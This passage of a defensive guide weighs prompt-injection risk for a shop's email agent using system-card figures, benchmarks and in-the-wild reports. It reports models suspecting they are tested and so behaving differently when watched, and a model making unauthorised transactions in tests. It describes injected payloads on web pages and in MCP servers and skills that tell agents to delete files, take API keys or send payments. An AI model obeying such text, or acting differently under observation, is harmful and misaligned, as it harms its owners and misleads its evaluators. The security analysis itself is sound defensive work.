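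Running more tests does not make up for using a weak attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted Google DeepMind's weaker attacking agents in all 100 scenarios, which put the upper limit on those attackers' success at 3% of scenarios. That limit was correct, but agents running on Argon itself broke 13% of scenarios in the same number of tries, and more testing with the weaker attackers would not have revealed this.

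The agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The finding isn't specific to prompt injection, but it gives the shop a reason to fill its test copy with realistic customers and orders.

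### Reading a developer's claims

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany new models. To use an attack success rate from a card, an agent's owner has to know who attacked, how many tries they had, and which safeguards were on.

The same attack success rate can mean very different things depending on how many attempts it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% for the company's newest flagship, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the Arena. But Gemini's figure is for one attempt, while Astra's is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, Astra's rate for one attempt would be about 0.6%, and Gemini's for 15 would be about 74%.

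Safeguards can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. An owner who builds an agent on a developer's model should find out which of these safeguards come with the model.

| Model | Attacker | Tries | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 saved attacks from the Arena's 2026 rounds | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
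| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated tests, built on GPT-Red | Averaged per query | Not stated with the result | 0.21% of attacks succeeded |
| Gemini 4 Argon | A swarm of agents running on Argon, which revised their attacks | Up to 320 per scenario | Off | 34% of scenarios broken |

OpenAI's automated tests resemble the attacks used in Astra's training, so the Arena's attacks, which outsiders wrote, are better evidence. But the Arena's attacks are saved texts, and an attacker who revised them for Astra would probably do better. The swarm revised its attacks and had many more tries, so its higher figure doesn't show that Argon is less secure than Astra.

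OpenAI reports its internal result as robustness, which rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Attacks therefore succeeded about one-eighteenth as often against Astra as against Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages apply to OpenAI's test environments and aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

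Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Its attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark should therefore be roughly no higher than Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 tries. Anthropic tested the model in coding and computer use without the extra safeguards of its products. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists text pasted into user messages among the inputs the new model handles differently. An owner who upgrades should therefore test that route again, despite the good benchmark results.

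A result labelled "without safeguards" may need qualification. In the injection tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, as in the finished product, the older Opus 4.8 may answer in place of Fable when a classifier blocks a request. The result then describes both models and the classifier together.

Comparing figures from two companies' cards is risky even when the benchmark has the same name. In the passage Schneier quotes from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol fails 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but OpenAI's card gives 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. The attacks, the model's settings or the safeguards may have differed. Until someone explains the gap, nobody can say how much of the difference between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% is due to the models. OpenAI also says it tested Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't say so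 of Sol, so the drop from Sol's 27.0% to Astra's 8.5% may come partly from the safeguards.

An owner should also look for the test whose conditions are most like their own agent's work. Opus 4.6, which often failed when it operated a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but that most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical screens. The shop's assistant never operates a screen, so Haiku may be good enough for it, though the shop's own tests would have to confirm this.

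### Attacks outside the laboratory

The shop can't use these figures to predict how many attacks it will face. Reports of real attacks aren't enough either, because finding a hostile text is different from detecting an attempt on a particular agent, and neither proves that anyone lost money or data.

Most of the evidence concerns hostile text. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten injections it had found on web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of them. One was a false notice that the copyright owner forbade AI systems to answer questions about the page, and another was an instruction to credit a consultant and recommend his services. More dangerous ones were written to make a coding agent delete files, obtain an API key, or send $5,000 through a payment link.

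The last of these included complete payment instructions, which Forcepoint takes as a sign that its author meant it for immediate use. That is reasonable evidence of intent, but the magazine mentions no victim. Many of the injections used stock phrases that are easy to search for. Such a search would probably miss text like the ShadowLeak attack email, which looked like routine business, so the ten examples are weak evidence of how much hostile text exists.

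An agent's tools can also contain hostile text. Ox Security, which sells software protection, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including code packages, MCP servers and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular job. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. The shares among all servers and skills must be lower. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, presumably counting only flagged ones.

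Two of Ox's other findings are relevant to the shop's connector. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large library of JavaScript code. It also found that 82% of the malicious components were already malicious in the first version it saw, so watching for changes in an approved tool description would not have caught them.

Counts of detected attempts are harder to interpret. If the shop's detector wrongly flagged 2% of its honest mail, it would record 1,460 "attacks" a year even if nobody attacked it. One attacker who sends the same text to a thousand mailboxes may also add a thousand to the count. A company that sells detectors has no commercial reason to correct for either. Even an accurate count of detected attempts would show only that someone tried, and it would leave out the attempts that matter most, which are the ones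 no detector caught.

Few cases of harm have been confirmed. Neither Forcepoint's findings nor Ox's, as the magazine describes them, include a confirmed loss. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak, and the thief who got into Vercel used a stolen token rather than injected text. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft like ShadowLeak leaves no trace on the victim's own network, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents with injected text.

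The shop therefore doesn't know how many attackers will come or how skilled they will be, so it can't calculate its expected loss by multiplying a success rate by a number of attacks. It does know the most it can lose through each tool, which is a sounder basis for the decision.

### The decision for each tool

The decision should also take into account how much the agent saves. If an employee earns £15 an hour and needs four minutes per email, answering 200 emails a day by hand costs £200. The shop can lose at most £1,000 a day through the payments key, which is five days' savings. If nobody checks the refunds between Friday morning and Monday morning, the loss could reach £3,000. A shop that could afford this once or twice a year can let the agent issue some refunds without approval, but someone should review them every day, including weekends.

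| Action | Decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email it is answering and earlier ones from the same sender | Runs alone | Software outside the assistant restricts each search to that sender |
| Read help articles | Runs alone | The shop's own function replaces the outside connector |
| Reply to the sender | Runs alone if the reply passes the email rule | No other recipients, no outside links, 300 messages a day |
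| Send any other email | An employee approves | The prompt shows the whole message |
| Refund up to £50 for goods the warehouse has received | Runs alone | The payments service checks the return; one refund per order, 20 a day |
| Refund up to £50 with no return on record | An employee approves | The prompt shows the shop's records beside the customer's claim |
| Refund more than £50 | An employee pays it | The assistant's key can't |
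| Change files, or search other customers' mail | Removed | The assistant has no function for either |

The only new change is to remove the connector. The assistant uses it only to read help articles, which the shop could copy to a folder each night and serve with a few lines of its own code. The vendor's tool descriptions would then no longer reach the model, leaving customers' emails as the only source of hostile text and reducing the six combinations of source and harm to three. Given what Ox found, this is well worth a day's work.

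Limiting each search to one sender's messages protects privacy better than any detector could. The mailbox credential can still open 6,000 messages, so the limit must be enforced by software that the assistant can't change. As long as the limit holds, the model never has another customer's details in its context, so it can't put them in a reply, whatever instructions an email contains. The assistant may still write something false or rude to the customer, and the shop must either accept that risk or read all 200 replies.

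For small refunds, the warehouse's record is the reliable check that Meta's Rule of Two requires. The check would be needed even without attackers, because a model that resists injections can evidently still spend money without permission. When OpenAI tested Astra on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar resources, it recorded unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%. Telling the model when to ask for confirmation lowered the rate to 4.3%. OpenAI deliberately made these tests hard, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

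The one harmful call that got through in the shop's 600 runs matters more than its 0.17% rate suggests. A model's failures are partly due to chance, but a fixed rule with a gap will fail every time someone repeats the attack. The shop should find out why both the rule and the payments service let the call through, close the gap, and rerun the tests before launch. If it can't close the gap for a particular action, it should hand that action to an employee.

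The customer chat window should stay closed for now. Opening it would let a hostile user revise their attack after every answer, and the shop hasn't yet set up the delegated tokens that would limit them to their own orders.

### Official advice on the remaining risk

This decision is close to David C's advice in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is to accept that some risk will remain and consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the limits above in place, a hostile customer with that access could read his own messages, write to himself, and claim refunds for goods the warehouse has recorded as received. The shop can tolerate all of these, but not malicious code on its website, so no test result would justify restoring the function that would allow it.

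If tests have to keep changing, as the US agency CAISI advises, the shop's approval of its assistant should have an expiry date. It would be reasonable to test the assistant with new attacks every three months, as well as after each change. The two agencies' advice works well together because firm limits protect the shop from attackers stronger than its testers, and repeated tests can reveal that a limit doesn't work as the shop believed.

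Developers acknowledge that some risk remains. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as still a meaningful risk. Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). The company advises owners to allow only the network destinations an agent needs and to review the list regularly, because allowing a destination permits everything the agent might do there.

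The shop could follow David C's other suggestion and do part of the job without a language model. Its software already tracks returned goods, so it could pay those refunds as soon as the warehouse records a return, without a model reading any email. The assistant would then need the payments key only for refunds that an employee has approved. Customers who wanted an exchange instead would have to say so on the returns form. A shop that finds £1,000 a day too much to risk should probably choose this arrangement.
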